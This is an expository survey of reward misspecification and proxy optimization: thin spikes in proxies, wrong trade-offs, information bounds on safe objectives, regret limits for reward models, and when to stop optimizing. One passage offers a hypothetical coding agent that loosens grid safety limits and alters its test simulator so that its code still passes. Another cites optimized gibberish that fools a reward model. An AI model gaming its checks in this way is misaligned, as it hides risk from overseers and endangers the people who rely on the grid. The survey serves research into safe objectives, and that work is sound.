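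Testing the worst state directly helps very little. If researchers test only that state, and no other state has the same welfare, the proxy can't spike exactly there, but it can spike right beside it. Welfare can then end up arbitrarily close to zero.

Limiting how steeply the proxy can change makes a spike easier to detect, but random sampling can still miss it when the states have many dimensions. Suppose neither *U* nor the proxy can change by more than 2 per unit of distance. If the proxy is 1 at a state where *U* is 0, the gap between them narrows by at most 4 per unit of distance, so it remains above 0.02 for a distance of 0.245 in every direction. On a line, this region contains at least 24.5% of the states, and a test with β at 10% would exclude the proxy. In a cube with ten dimensions, the region may contain only about two millionths of the states, so it can be very hard to find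 by random sampling even though it is fairly wide in every direction.

### Why the danger can appear late

A rare bad state does little harm until the optimizer is strong. Suppose that half of a million states have a welfare of 0.9, the other half have 0.4, and one additional state has 0. The proxy equals welfare in the first million states but is 1 in the additional one. With a Boltzmann optimizer and equal starting probabilities, average welfare rises from 0.65 at a strength of 0 to 0.90 at a strength of 10, and is still 0.86 at 100. It falls to 0.12 at 150 and almost zero at 200. If the bad state were a thousand times rarer, the collapse would happen at a strength only about 69 higher.

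People watching this agent would see a long improvement and then a sudden collapse. Cross and colleagues fear that a runaway could occur without warning for much the same reason. They suggest designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options.

The model, however, leaves out how long it takes to find the bad state. A Boltzmann optimizer uses every state's score at once, while an actual agent has to search. If nothing about the surrounding states indicates a narrow spike in the proxy's score, the search could take longer than the agent has. How soon a hidden error causes harm therefore depends on the agent's search method as well as on the proxy.

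### The right attributes with the wrong trade-offs

A proxy passes Cross and colleagues' third test if it rises with every attribute that people value. Such a proxy includes every attribute, unlike those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but it can still trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. One example is Neth's unweighted sum of two goods that people value unequally.

The result depends on the Pareto frontier, which is the set of feasible states where raising one attribute means lowering another. If the feasible region is missing part of its boundary, the frontier also includes boundary points that the agent can approach but not reach. For any bounded feasible region, some η-catastrophic proxy passes the test exactly when some state on the frontier has a welfare of η or less. The worst case is the lowest human welfare on the frontier.

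A proxy that rises with every attribute must be highest on the frontier, because from any other state the agent could increase one attribute without reducing another. But for each state on the frontier, Cross and colleagues construct a continuous proxy that rises with every attribute and has its only maximum at that state. A proxy that passes the test could therefore lead the agent to any state on the frontier.

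In a simple example, welfare depends on two nonnegative attributes, *x* and *y*, and the feasible region is a quarter disc of radius 1, where *x*² + *y*² is at most 1. The frontier is the arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If welfare is 0.5*x* + 0.5*y*, the best state is about (0.71, 0.71), with a welfare of 0.707. The worst points on the frontier are its two ends, where welfare is 0.5, a loss of 29%. If welfare is 0.1*x* + 0.9*y*, the best state is about (0.11, 0.99), with a welfare of 0.906. The worst point on the frontier is then (1, 0), where welfare is 0.1, a loss of 89%.

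The proxy *x* + *y*³/2 rises with both attributes and reaches its maximum at the corner (1, 0). The maximum of a weighted sum with two positive weights can approach this corner but never reach it. The table gives the regret, as a share of the best welfare, for *x* + *y*³/2 and two weighted sums.

| Proxy | Where the agent ends | Regret if *U* = 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* | Regret if *U* = 0.1*x* + 0.9*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
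| *x* + *y* | (0.71, 0.71) | 0% | 22% |
| 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* | (0.99, 0.11) | 22% | 78% |
| *x* + *y*³/2 | (1, 0) | 29% | 89% |

The possible loss depends as much on the shape of the frontier as on the weights. Suppose *x* and *y* can each be as high as 1, and their sum can be as high as 1.9. The frontier is now a short line from (1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1). With welfare at 0.1*x* + 0.9*y*, the best state gives 0.99 and the worst frontier point gives 0.91, so no proxy that passes can lose more than about 8%. If people could have the full amount of both attributes at once, the frontier would be a single point and no welfare would be lost, because there would be no trade-offs to make.

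These losses are all regret, which is measured against the best achievable welfare rather than the starting state. If welfare weights both components equally, an agent that moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) leaves welfare at 0.5. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the same move reduces welfare from 0.5 to 0.1.

A total loss requires an unusual feasible region, one with a point on the frontier that is also the worst feasible state for people. Any other feasible state with less of one attribute than that point must therefore have more of another. A diamond has such points at its left and right corners if it is tilted so that moving between them always trades one attribute for the other. The quarter disc has none, because (0, 0) is worse than every state on the arc. Cross and colleagues consider regions that allow a total loss possible but not very natural.

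### How likely such proxies are

None of these theorems gives the probability that training will produce a bad proxy. Cross and colleagues describe their spiked proxy as unnatural and expect that the most natural proxies that pass a strict test would serve people well. This caveat matters less for the third test, because a proxy with swapped weights is as simple as the correct one. In the quarter disc, swapping the weights 0.1 and 0.9 loses 78% of the maximum welfare.

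An estimate of the probability would need evidence about which functions actual training methods favour. Assuming that training favours simple functions is not enough. A simplicity prior gives a function more probability if a shorter computer program can produce it, but the program's length depends on the programming language. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can make the probability of a particular function as high or as low as one likes.

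Reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers in place of human judges, can have large errors that random sampling would miss but optimization can find. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a top-ranked reward model gave random gibberish low scores but scored some optimized gibberish above good answers. The finding does not show that a reward model's highest score belongs to the worst possible answer, as it does in the theorem.

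The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that a reward model must be reliable wherever optimization will lead, as well as accurate on held-out human comparisons. Like a check of held-out accuracy, a test that samples states from a fixed distribution can miss spikes in the states that optimization reaches.

### Testing for the largest error

A test could instead limit the difference between the proxy and *U* at every state. This would exclude the spike, and if the difference never exceeded 0.05, regret could not exceed 0.1. Such a test is hard to carry out because an error in a tiny region can change the result, and a sample may miss that region.

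Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, give a mathematical reason for pessimism. They study how many sampled values a learner needs to reconstruct an unknown ReLU network, a common type of neural network. The number grows only moderately with the number of inputs if a small average error is enough, but guaranteeing a small error everywhere can require a number that grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of layers. For one class of networks with 15 inputs and seven layers, guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 everywhere would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. Choosing each sample based on the previous ones does not avoid the problem.

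In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 values of a function with a single input. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, almost 70 times the average.

Their theorem covers a learner that must succeed for every network in a broad class and knows nothing else about the target, so it does not prove that a test of the largest error is impossible for human welfare. Some other classes are much easier to learn. For example, a polynomial in one variable of degree less than *m* can be recovered exactly from its values at *m* points. Researchers who knew that *U* had a similarly simple structure might be able to limit the error everywhere. They can inspect the proxy's parameters, but they learn about *U* mainly by asking people to judge particular cases, and those judgments alone do not establish that its structure is simple.

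## How much information an outcome-based objective must contain to be safe

Cross and colleagues cannot calculate how likely a catastrophic proxy is, because their model has no prior, meaning a probability distribution over the possibilities. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treating people's preferences and the agent's environment as random. They calculate the minimum number of bits of information about those preferences that a proxy must contain for a perfectly skilled agent to keep average welfare above a safety threshold. A proxy with fewer bits misses the threshold, whether the designer wrote it in code or trained it on human judgments.

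The result covers only consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. It excludes deontological objectives, which score the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate humans. True welfare lies between −1 and 1, so the argument, unlike the compactness theorem, doesn't need welfare to fall without limit.

### Contemporary and primordial value

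Contemporary value is the highest average welfare an agent can achieve with a policy chosen without knowing anything about the environment or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there. It would be useless but would leave the world much as it was. Marklund and colleagues therefore treat contemporary value as the value of the world before any AI acts, which makes it the baseline in this model.

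Primordial value is the average welfare that results when the agent knows its environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function unrelated to people's preferences. If some unrelated functions are better for people than others, the definition uses the best one. If the same robot were superintelligent and maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images, it would rearrange the world until the images scored well, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. Primordial value should be close to zero, because most arrangements of the world contain nothing that people particularly love or hate.

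An agent with no skill thus does less harm than a highly skilled agent with an unrelated goal. Suppose a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as it does today. If it acts at random, it is unlikely to get any code change accepted. But suppose it is very capable and its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. These changes raise both the proxy and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could fix either problem after noticing it, but there are too many possible problems to list in advance.

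Performance counts as catastrophic if average welfare is below a threshold chosen by the analyst. The threshold can be as low as the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, called the primordial term here, and as high as the contemporary value. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent that always delivers welfare of 0.49 is catastrophic, and so is one that delivers 1 with a probability of 49% and 0 otherwise.

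The definition has two weaknesses, which the same three researchers address in a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). First, a single threshold does not distinguish a small loss from a large one. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people below the baseline, but that is not a catastrophe. Second, primordial value depends on what a skilled agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is hard to know. The researchers call a definition of this kind "problematic" for that reason.

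They replace contemporary value with the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent. They replace primordial value with "orthogonal value", the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and has the shortest possible description. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities from blocks, an example is filling the world with random blocks or only air. This would erase a player's city, but it would be very unlikely to produce the buildings that the player most detests. The degree of catastrophe is the share of the gap between these two values that people lose. In a small grid world where the values are 7.8 and 0, an agent that delivers 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. These changes do not affect the theorem below, because under its assumptions any outcome selected without regard to people's preferences has the same average value.

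### The minimum number of bits

Theorem 1 states that if average welfare reaches the threshold, then

*I* ≥ *D* / *p*

where *I* is the information that the proxy carries about true welfare, *D* is the KL factor and *p* is the greatest expected attainability of any outcome.

*I* is the mutual information between the proxy and true welfare, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. If the designer conveys people's preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must contain at least *I* bits. A message whose length varies with the preferences can be shorter on average, but only by about 23 bits at most when the minimum is 2.3 million bits.

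The KL factor measures how far the threshold *t* is above the primordial term *b*. It is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability *t* and one that lands heads with probability *b*:

*D* = *t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))

With *t* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.01, this is 0.5 × 5.64 − 0.5 × 0.99, or about 2.33 bits.

An outcome's attainability in a given environment is the highest probability with which any policy can produce it. Its expected attainability is the average of this probability over all the environments the prior allows, and *p* is the highest expected attainability of any outcome.

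The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximizes the proxy exactly. It also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy beforehand, knowing only what people's preferences reveal about the environment. Finally, it assumes that people's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the welfare of one outcome provides no information about the welfare of any other.

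### Why the proxy needs a contingency plan

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, with a welfare of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a welfare of 0. The environment makes one outcome in ten attainable, regardless of whether it is safe. Policies are mostly harmless: 60% of them lead to safe attainable outcomes and 40% to unsafe ones. (Both percentages can hold because there are infinitely many policies and outcomes.)

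An agent that picks a policy blindly has a 60% chance of a safe outcome, so contemporary value is 0.6. A skilled agent works out where every policy leads and chooses among the attainable outcomes by proxy score. If the proxy has nothing to do with safety, only 1% of the skilled agent's choices are safe, so primordial value is 0.01. Most policies happen to be harmless, which helps the blind agent but not the skilled one, because the skilled agent chooses an outcome first and then a policy that produces it.

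If the outcomes are divided at random into ten groups and the environment makes only one group attainable, the agent takes the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. The designer does not know which group it will be, so average welfare can reach 0.5 only if the top-scoring outcome is safe in half the groups on average. Without information about people's preferences, it would be safe in only 1% of them. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group. The groups are independent, so information about one does not help with the others, and the proxy needs at least 23.3 bits for all ten.

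The proxy therefore has to put many safe outcomes at the top of its ranking. If it put only one there, the agent would probably be unable to produce it and would take the next outcome, which might be unsafe. With many there, the agent goes down the ranking until it reaches one it can attain. It looks at 1/*p* outcomes on average, which is why *p* appears in the denominator.

The theorem depends on the agent choosing only by outcomes, even when it breaks ties. A proxy that gives every outcome the same score contains no information. If the agent broke ties by taking the first policy on a fixed list, it would behave like the blind agent and achieve 0.6 with zero bits, which would contradict the theorem. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that it breaks ties by a fixed ranking of outcomes. An instruction to do nothing would also preserve roughly the contemporary value with very few bits,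 but it scores actions, so the theorem does not cover it.

### Comparing the bound with a training set

If the greatest attainability is one in a million, a KL factor of 2.33 bits gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short novel in plain text. If the greatest attainability is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 2.3 trillion bits, or 290 gigabytes.

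Attainability matters far more than the primordial term. Reducing the primordial term from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the KL factor only from 2.33 to 3.98 bits, whereas reducing attainability tenfold multiplies the minimum by ten. The threshold can also matter a great deal. With a threshold of 0.02, just above the primordial term of 0.01, the minimum is only about 5,600 bits at an attainability of one in a million.

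A real objective can meet the bound only if its designer can supply enough information. The sizes in the following table are illustrative assumptions. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit if the designer selects the pairs without regard to people's preferences. A reward model cannot carry more information than its parameters can store, however large its training set.

| Assumed source of information | Most it can supply | Bound exceeds this if attainability is below |
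|---|---|---|
| 1 million choices between two answers | 1 million bits | 1 in 430,000 |
| Reward model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters | 128 billion bits | 1 in 55 billion |
| 10 terabytes of text | 80 trillion bits | 1 in 34 trillion |

These figures favour the designer, since much of the text would have little to do with people's preferences. Meeting the theorem's bound is also necessary but not sufficient for a proxy to be safe, because a designer could easily supply that much information and still leave out what matters.

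For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. An outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write out. The contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of these records. But writing out a record takes far more information than identifying a safe one. If 1% of records are safe, a designer can identify one with about 7 bits on average by giving its position in an agreed list. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the primordial term would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

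Safe records could be that rare if nearly all possible records are meaningless noise. A short description of what ordinary records look like would then rule out most of the noise, but it doesn't help in the theorem, because the theorem assumes that each outcome's welfare is independent of every other's.

### When similar outcomes have similar value

Independence is the theorem's least realistic assumption. It implies that the agent cannot infer from people's objection to a blackout at noon whether they would object to one a second later. It also lets irrelevant details inflate the bound. If the record of an outcome includes 40 coin flips that the agent cannot influence, no exact record has an attainability above about one in a trillion. The bound is then about 2.6 trillion bits, even if nobody cares how the coins land.

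Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same welfare, and welfare is still independent across cells. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is the expected attainability of the most attainable cell. In the coin example, a cell can contain all records that differ only in the flips. If the agent can always reach that cell, the minimum falls to 2.33 bits.

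Marklund and colleagues nevertheless doubt that generalizing between outcomes will solve the problem. They consider environments without chance events and argue that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case, all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments, so reaching the cell is no easier than reaching any one of them. If that attainability is one in a million, the objective still needs at least 2.3 million bits. But if the attainability of outcomes within a cell varied independently, the minimum would fall to about 2,330 bits with 1,000 outcomes per cell, and to less than 4 bits with a million.

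The more realistic case depends on why outcomes are unattainable. If biology rules out a certain kind of cure, every variant of that cure fails too. If a plan fails only because it assumes the wrong weather, a variant for the actual weather will work. Marklund and colleagues' argument holds for obstacles that rule out all the variants together, and nobody has estimated how common these are in a realistic task.

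Because *p* is set by the most attainable cell, the bound is small whenever the agent can nearly always achieve one desirable result. For example, a chess program that can beat almost any opponent needs only a brief objective, checkmate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues similarly, without the mathematics, that an incomplete objective is not necessarily unsafe, because whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. The theorem is most worrying for open-ended tasks in environments that the designer cannot predict. Even there, the size of the bound depends on whether people's preferences divide outcomes into a few broad cells or a huge number of narrow ones.

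### Goldilocks' Law

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that maximizes its proxy without restraint. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, shows that a weaker optimizer can do better than the contemporary value even with a very poor proxy.

The weaker agent starts from a base policy that picks at random among the best uninformed policies. It then chooses new probabilities for these policies to maximize λ times the average proxy value, minus the KL divergence from the base policy. The solution is again the Boltzmann optimizer, applied to policies instead of states, with strength λ.

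The theorem applies when there are finitely many policies and outcomes and some chance that the best uninformed policies actually differ in welfare. Under these conditions, for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with at most that much information raises average welfare above the contemporary value at some positive λ.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of true welfare plus random noise. When λ is close to zero, the noise cancels out on average but the welfare term does not, so welfare initially rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the variance of welfare among the starting policies.

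Suppose one of two policies gives a welfare of 0.8 and the other gives 0.4, but the designer can't tell which is which. Average welfare starts at 0.6, with a variance of 0.04. If the proxy is a tenth of true welfare plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, average welfare rises at an initial rate of 0.004 per unit of λ, reaching about 0.602 at a λ of 0.5. The proxy contains less than a thousandth of a bit of information about which policy is better, but using it still raises average welfare slightly.

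The gain can therefore be tiny, and the theorem gives no method for obtaining it. The proof constructs the proxy from true welfare, which the designer doesn't fully know. The theorem also doesn't identify the λ at which welfare peaks, and finding it by experiment would require measuring true welfare as the agent grows stronger. The result also depends on well-behaved noise, since a KL penalty may not prevent a bad outcome when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

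Developers already limit optimization in ways that resemble the theorem, by penalizing a language model for departing from its pretrained version and by stopping training early. Both methods limit how much the agent learns about its environment, but they may also prevent it from finding the valuable solutions people wanted it for.

### Learning preferences after the agent has seen the world

Marklund and colleagues see more promise in an agent that keeps learning what people want as it works. The designer could correct the agent after seeing what it does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or infer preferences from the environment.

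The toy problem illustrates how much continual learning might reduce the information a designer must supply. With an attainability of one in a million, a proxy fixed in advance has to cover a million groups, which takes 2.33 million bits. Once the agent knows which group is attainable, the designer only needs to supply information about that group, and the minimum falls to 2.33 bits. This assumes that the agent reports its options honestly and accepts the answer, and that people can recognize a safe outcome before it happens. Marklund and colleagues do not prove that continual learning prevents catastrophe, and they leave the conditions under which it would to future work.

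They also leave open whether the theorem applies to most systems in use today. Developers usually train a model, stop early and deploy it with its parameters fixed. Such a model does not explicitly maximize an objective over outcomes, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did.

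## From error in a reward model to loss of true welfare

A developer usually cannot tell how many bits of information about human preferences a reward model contains, but can more easily compare the model's scores with human ratings on a sample of cases. Several theorems give a limit on regret based on the error measured this way. The limit is strong if the error is small everywhere, but depends on which cases were sampled if the error is small only on average.

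### A limit on the error everywhere

Suppose an agent earns a true reward between 0 and 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ, it can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. The agent maximizes a learned reward that differs from the true reward by at most ε in every situation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that regret is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

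The proof has three steps. First, the true and proxy rewards differ by at most ε at every time step, so the true and proxy values of any fixed policy differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Second, the agent maximizes the proxy, so its policy has a proxy value at least as high as that of the policy that is best for people. Third, the proxy can undervalue the best policy by at most ε/(1 − γ) and overvalue the agent's policy by at most the same amount, so the true values of the two policies differ by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

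With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, and any policy's proxy value differs from its true value by at most 1. If the best policy is worth 100, its proxy value is at least 99. The agent's policy therefore has a proxy value of at least 99 and a true value of at least 98, so regret is at most 2. A stronger optimizer cannot do more damage than this, because the agent in the proof already maximizes the proxy. If an agent falls short of the highest proxy value, the limit on regret rises by at most the shortfall.

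Tětek and colleagues show with a simple example that no tighter limit is possible. One action always gives a true reward of 1 and another gives 0.98, but the learned reward is 0.99 for both. An agent that maximizes the learned reward can therefore always take the worse action and earn a total of 98 instead of 100.

Random errors also cause losses rather than cancelling out. Suppose the learned reward is 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low with equal probability, independently for each action and step, but can never exceed 1. In a quarter of cases, both actions then score 0.99. If the agent takes the worse action in every such tie, it loses 0.5 in total, a quarter of the worst-case loss.

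The limit applies to an agent that knows how its environment works, but errors about the environment can cause much larger losses. In another example from Tětek and colleagues, a single failure ends all future reward. One action never causes failure and another causes it 2% of the time, but the agent believes the chance is 1% for both. Each belief is off by one percentage point, yet an agent that always takes the risky action loses about two thirds of the attainable reward of 100. The loss is so large because each failure removes all later reward, whereas errors in the reward add up from step to step.

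Tětek and colleagues mainly study agents that can rewrite themselves. They find that an error in the reward does not grow worse in such agents, so the limit of 2 in the example also applies at every later time. Imperfect optimization is more dangerous because discounting gives later losses less weight. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01, as valued at the start, may turn itself into one that loses the entire 100 about 900 steps later.

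The limit on regret is only as reliable as the evidence for ε. Berner and colleagues showed that guaranteeing a neural network's error is small everywhere can require an impossibly large number of samples. A developer may therefore know only the average error.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose an agent chooses once among 1,000 actions, and the developer has checked the learned reward on data in which each action appears equally often. The learned reward is exact for 999 actions, the best of which is worth 0.99. The remaining action is worth 0, but its learned reward is 1. The average error is only 0.001, yet an agent that maximizes the learned reward picks the bad action and loses 0.99, almost the whole range. Cross and colleagues' thin spike works the same way.

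Whether an average error limits regret depends on coverage, which is how often the data contain the situations the optimized agent reaches. Researchers usually measure it with a coverage coefficient *C*, which is larger when coverage is worse. For a single choice, *C* is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest relevant action in the data. Here each action makes up a thousandth of the data, so *C* is 1,000.

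The argument for the uniform limit also gives a limit in terms of *C*. Regret is at most the error on the action the agent takes plus the error on the best action. Each of these actions makes up at least 1/*C* of the data, so its error is at most *C* times what it contributes to the average. The two contributions together cannot exceed the average error itself. Therefore:

regret ≤ *C* × average error

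In the example, the limit is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is the whole range, so it gives no protection. With ten actions and the same average error, the limit would be 0.01. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because each action's share of the data stays the same.

In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for reward models that score answers to prompts. They measure error by its root mean square, which gives large errors more weight than a plain average does. They ignore any error that shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, since it cannot change which answer scores highest.

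To calculate *C*, Lee and colleagues consider every reward function that the learning method could have produced. For each prompt, they take the answers that at least one of these functions would rank first, find the one that is rarest in the data, and divide 1 by its probability. *C* is the average of these numbers over all prompts. An agent that always gives the top-scoring answer then has a regret of at most 2√(*C* − 1) times the root-mean-square error. (For a single choice, *C* − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the data and an agent that always picks the rarest of these answers.)

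In the example with 1,000 actions, the root-mean-square error is about 0.032 and √999 is about 31.6, so the limit is about 2, twice the largest possible loss. Language models can have far worse coverage because they can produce a huge number of answers. If *C* is a million, the limit is below the largest possible loss only when the root-mean-square error is below 0.0005. If an answer that could rank first never appears in the data for some prompt, *C* is infinite.

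Lee and colleagues also prove a limit for a more cautious agent, which gives lower scores to policies that the data cover poorly. This limit requires good data coverage of only the best policy.

### A lower bound for every learning method

A better learning method might seem able to avoid the factor of √*C*. Lee and colleagues prove that in the worst case none can. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner has *N* ratings and a set of *K* candidate reward functions, and even the best candidate has a root-mean-square error of *s*. For every learning method, there is then a case with coverage coefficient *C* in which average regret is at least

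(1/48) × (*s*√*C* + √(*C* log₂*K* / *N*))

The theorem requires *s*² ≤ 1/(32*C*) and *N* ≥ *C* log₂*K*. The term with *N* comes from having too little data and shrinks as ratings accumulate. The term with *s* comes from misspecification, meaning that no candidate is right, and more ratings do not reduce it.

The proof builds cases in which each prompt has two possible answers, one of which appears only 1/*C* of the time in the data. This rare answer is slightly better than the common one for some prompts and slightly worse for others. For half of the prompts, weighted by probability, some candidate describes the differences correctly, but there are too few ratings to identify it. For the other half, every candidate scores the two answers equally. There are also so many of these prompts that the learner sees too few ratings of any one rare answer to judge it directly. Any learning method therefore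 has to guess which answer is better.

With *C* at 100 and *s* at its highest permitted value, about 0.018, the misspecification term guarantees a regret of at least 0.0037. Lee and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and an intermediate step in their proof gives a stronger lower bound of about 0.031. Their upper bound for a reward model with the same error is about 0.35. The true worst case may lie anywhere between about 0.031 and 0.35, but both bounds grow with the square root of *C*. Poor coverage therefore increases the regret that the same error can cause, even for an ideal learning method.

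The number of prompts in the construction grows with the number of ratings, so the result does not rule out success on one fixed task as data accumulate. The result is also compatible with the uniform limit. In these cases, the best candidate's largest error is 0.25, about 14 times its root-mean-square error, and the uniform limit would allow a regret of 0.5.

### A reward model that fits well and ranks badly

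Good coverage does not help if the training method favours the wrong reward function. Lee and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts and two answers.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of answer A | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| True reward of answer B | 0.75 | 0 |
| Share of answer A in the data | 25% | 75% |

Answer A is better than B by 0.125 for both prompts. But A appears in the data mostly with prompt 2, where all rewards are low, so its average rating is 0.31, compared with 0.56 for B.

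The learner has two candidate reward functions, both of which ignore the prompt. One correctly ranks A above B, giving them 0.125 and 0. The other gives each answer its average rating, which ranks B above A. The wrong candidate fits the ratings better, with a mean squared error of 0.105 against 0.281, so a learner that minimizes squared error chooses it. The agent then loses 0.125 on every prompt, even though *C* is only 4. More data make this mistake more likely, and with 100 sampled prompts its probability is at least 99.98%.

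Training on the differences between answers to the same prompt solves the problem, because the general level of each prompt's rewards cancels out. With two or more sampled answers per prompt, this method finds the right candidate with over 99% probability after ten prompts.

Lee and colleagues also compared the two methods on language model answers. They used a small Llama model to generate 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, covering chat, mathematics, programming and summarization. They used three existing reward models, one at a time, as the true reward. They trained simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and measured regret on the other 200. With at least 64 rated answers per training prompt, training on differences gave significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512 answers, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

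The experiment measures how well one scorer imitates another, so it does not show how much human welfare either method would preserve. In a simulation without shifts between prompts, training directly on the ratings gave lower regret than training on differences, because the data rarely contained both of the answers that mattered for a prompt. Training on differences removes only the errors that all answers to a prompt share. If raters overrate flattering answers, for example, the differences still contain that mistake.

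### Distances that reflect which policies score best

The uniform limit can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the learned reward is exactly half the true reward in every situation. It is wrong by up to 0.5, so the uniform limit allows a loss as large as the whole range of true reward. Yet the learned reward ranks all policies correctly, so an agent that maximizes it has no regret.

Researchers have therefore looked for distances between reward functions that depend only on how the functions rank policies. EPIC, from 2020, was an early proposal. The later STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret.

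To calculate the STARC distance between two reward functions, one first removes the parts of each that cannot affect the ranking of policies. In a single choice, for example, adding the same bonus to every action leaves their ranking unchanged. One then divides what remains of each function by its overall size to correct for scale, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains. The STARC distance is the distance between the two results.

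*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that without the lower bound, two reward functions could be far apart even though optimizing one in place of the other would lose little reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both bounds must agree with theirs up to constant factors.

The angle between two reward functions is a convenient measure of how far apart they are, once the parts that don't affect how they rank policies are removed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this angle throughout. At 0° the two functions rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders. Two reward functions drawn at random are usually close to 90° apart if there are many states and actions.

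### Why almost every proxy is hackable

An imperfect proxy would still be safe in one sense if no change of policy could raise the proxy while lowering true welfare. Researchers call such a proxy unhackable. According to Karwowski and colleagues, Joar Skalse and three other researchers proved in 2022 that no combination of environment and true reward allows a non-trivial proxy that is guaranteed to be unhackable. A trivial proxy, which gives all policies the same value, is unhackable but useless.

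A proxy reward can rank individual actions correctly and still misrank policies that choose among them at random. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.81 and 0. A policy that takes the best action 80.5% of the time and the worst one otherwise has an expected reward of 0.805 under both functions. Switching to the middle action raises the proxy reward to 0.81 but lowers true welfare to 0.8.

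A policy can shift its action probabilities slightly in many directions, and unless the angle between the proxy and the true reward is exactly zero, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. If the agent could choose only among the three pure actions, without randomizing, this proxy would be unhackable.

Hackability does not depend on the size of the loss, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The switch in the example lowers people's welfare by only 0.005. A proxy that leads to disaster and one that is wrong in the third decimal place are equally hackable, so a designer still needs a distance or an error limit to tell them apart.

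### When to stop optimizing

Karwowski and colleagues use the angle to explain why true welfare often rises and then falls as an agent optimizes a proxy. The following example is again a single choice, with an angle of 60°.

| Action | Proxy | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The agent starts by choosing at random and always changes its probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

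| Stage | Probability of A, B and C | Proxy | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The agent stops using C | 56%, 44%, 0% | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| End | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At first the agent moves probability from C to both A and B, which helps people. Once it no longer chooses C, it can raise the proxy further only by moving probability from B to A, which harms them. Welfare ends at half its starting level.

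The same thing can happen in tasks with many steps. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat sides. An agent that follows the steepest path starts inside this shape, and true welfare rises at first if the angle is below 90°. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and continue along the surface. Each turn may lead in a direction that lowers true welfare, and the proxy rises more slowly after each one.

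The designer can use this slowdown to decide when to stop optimizing. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. At each stage, the designer divides the gain in the proxy by the distance the occupancy measure moves, and stops the agent as soon as this rate falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, until then, no step can lower true welfare, whichever reward function within the angle is the true one. If the rate never rises, the rule also picks the point on the path where worst-case true welfare is highest.

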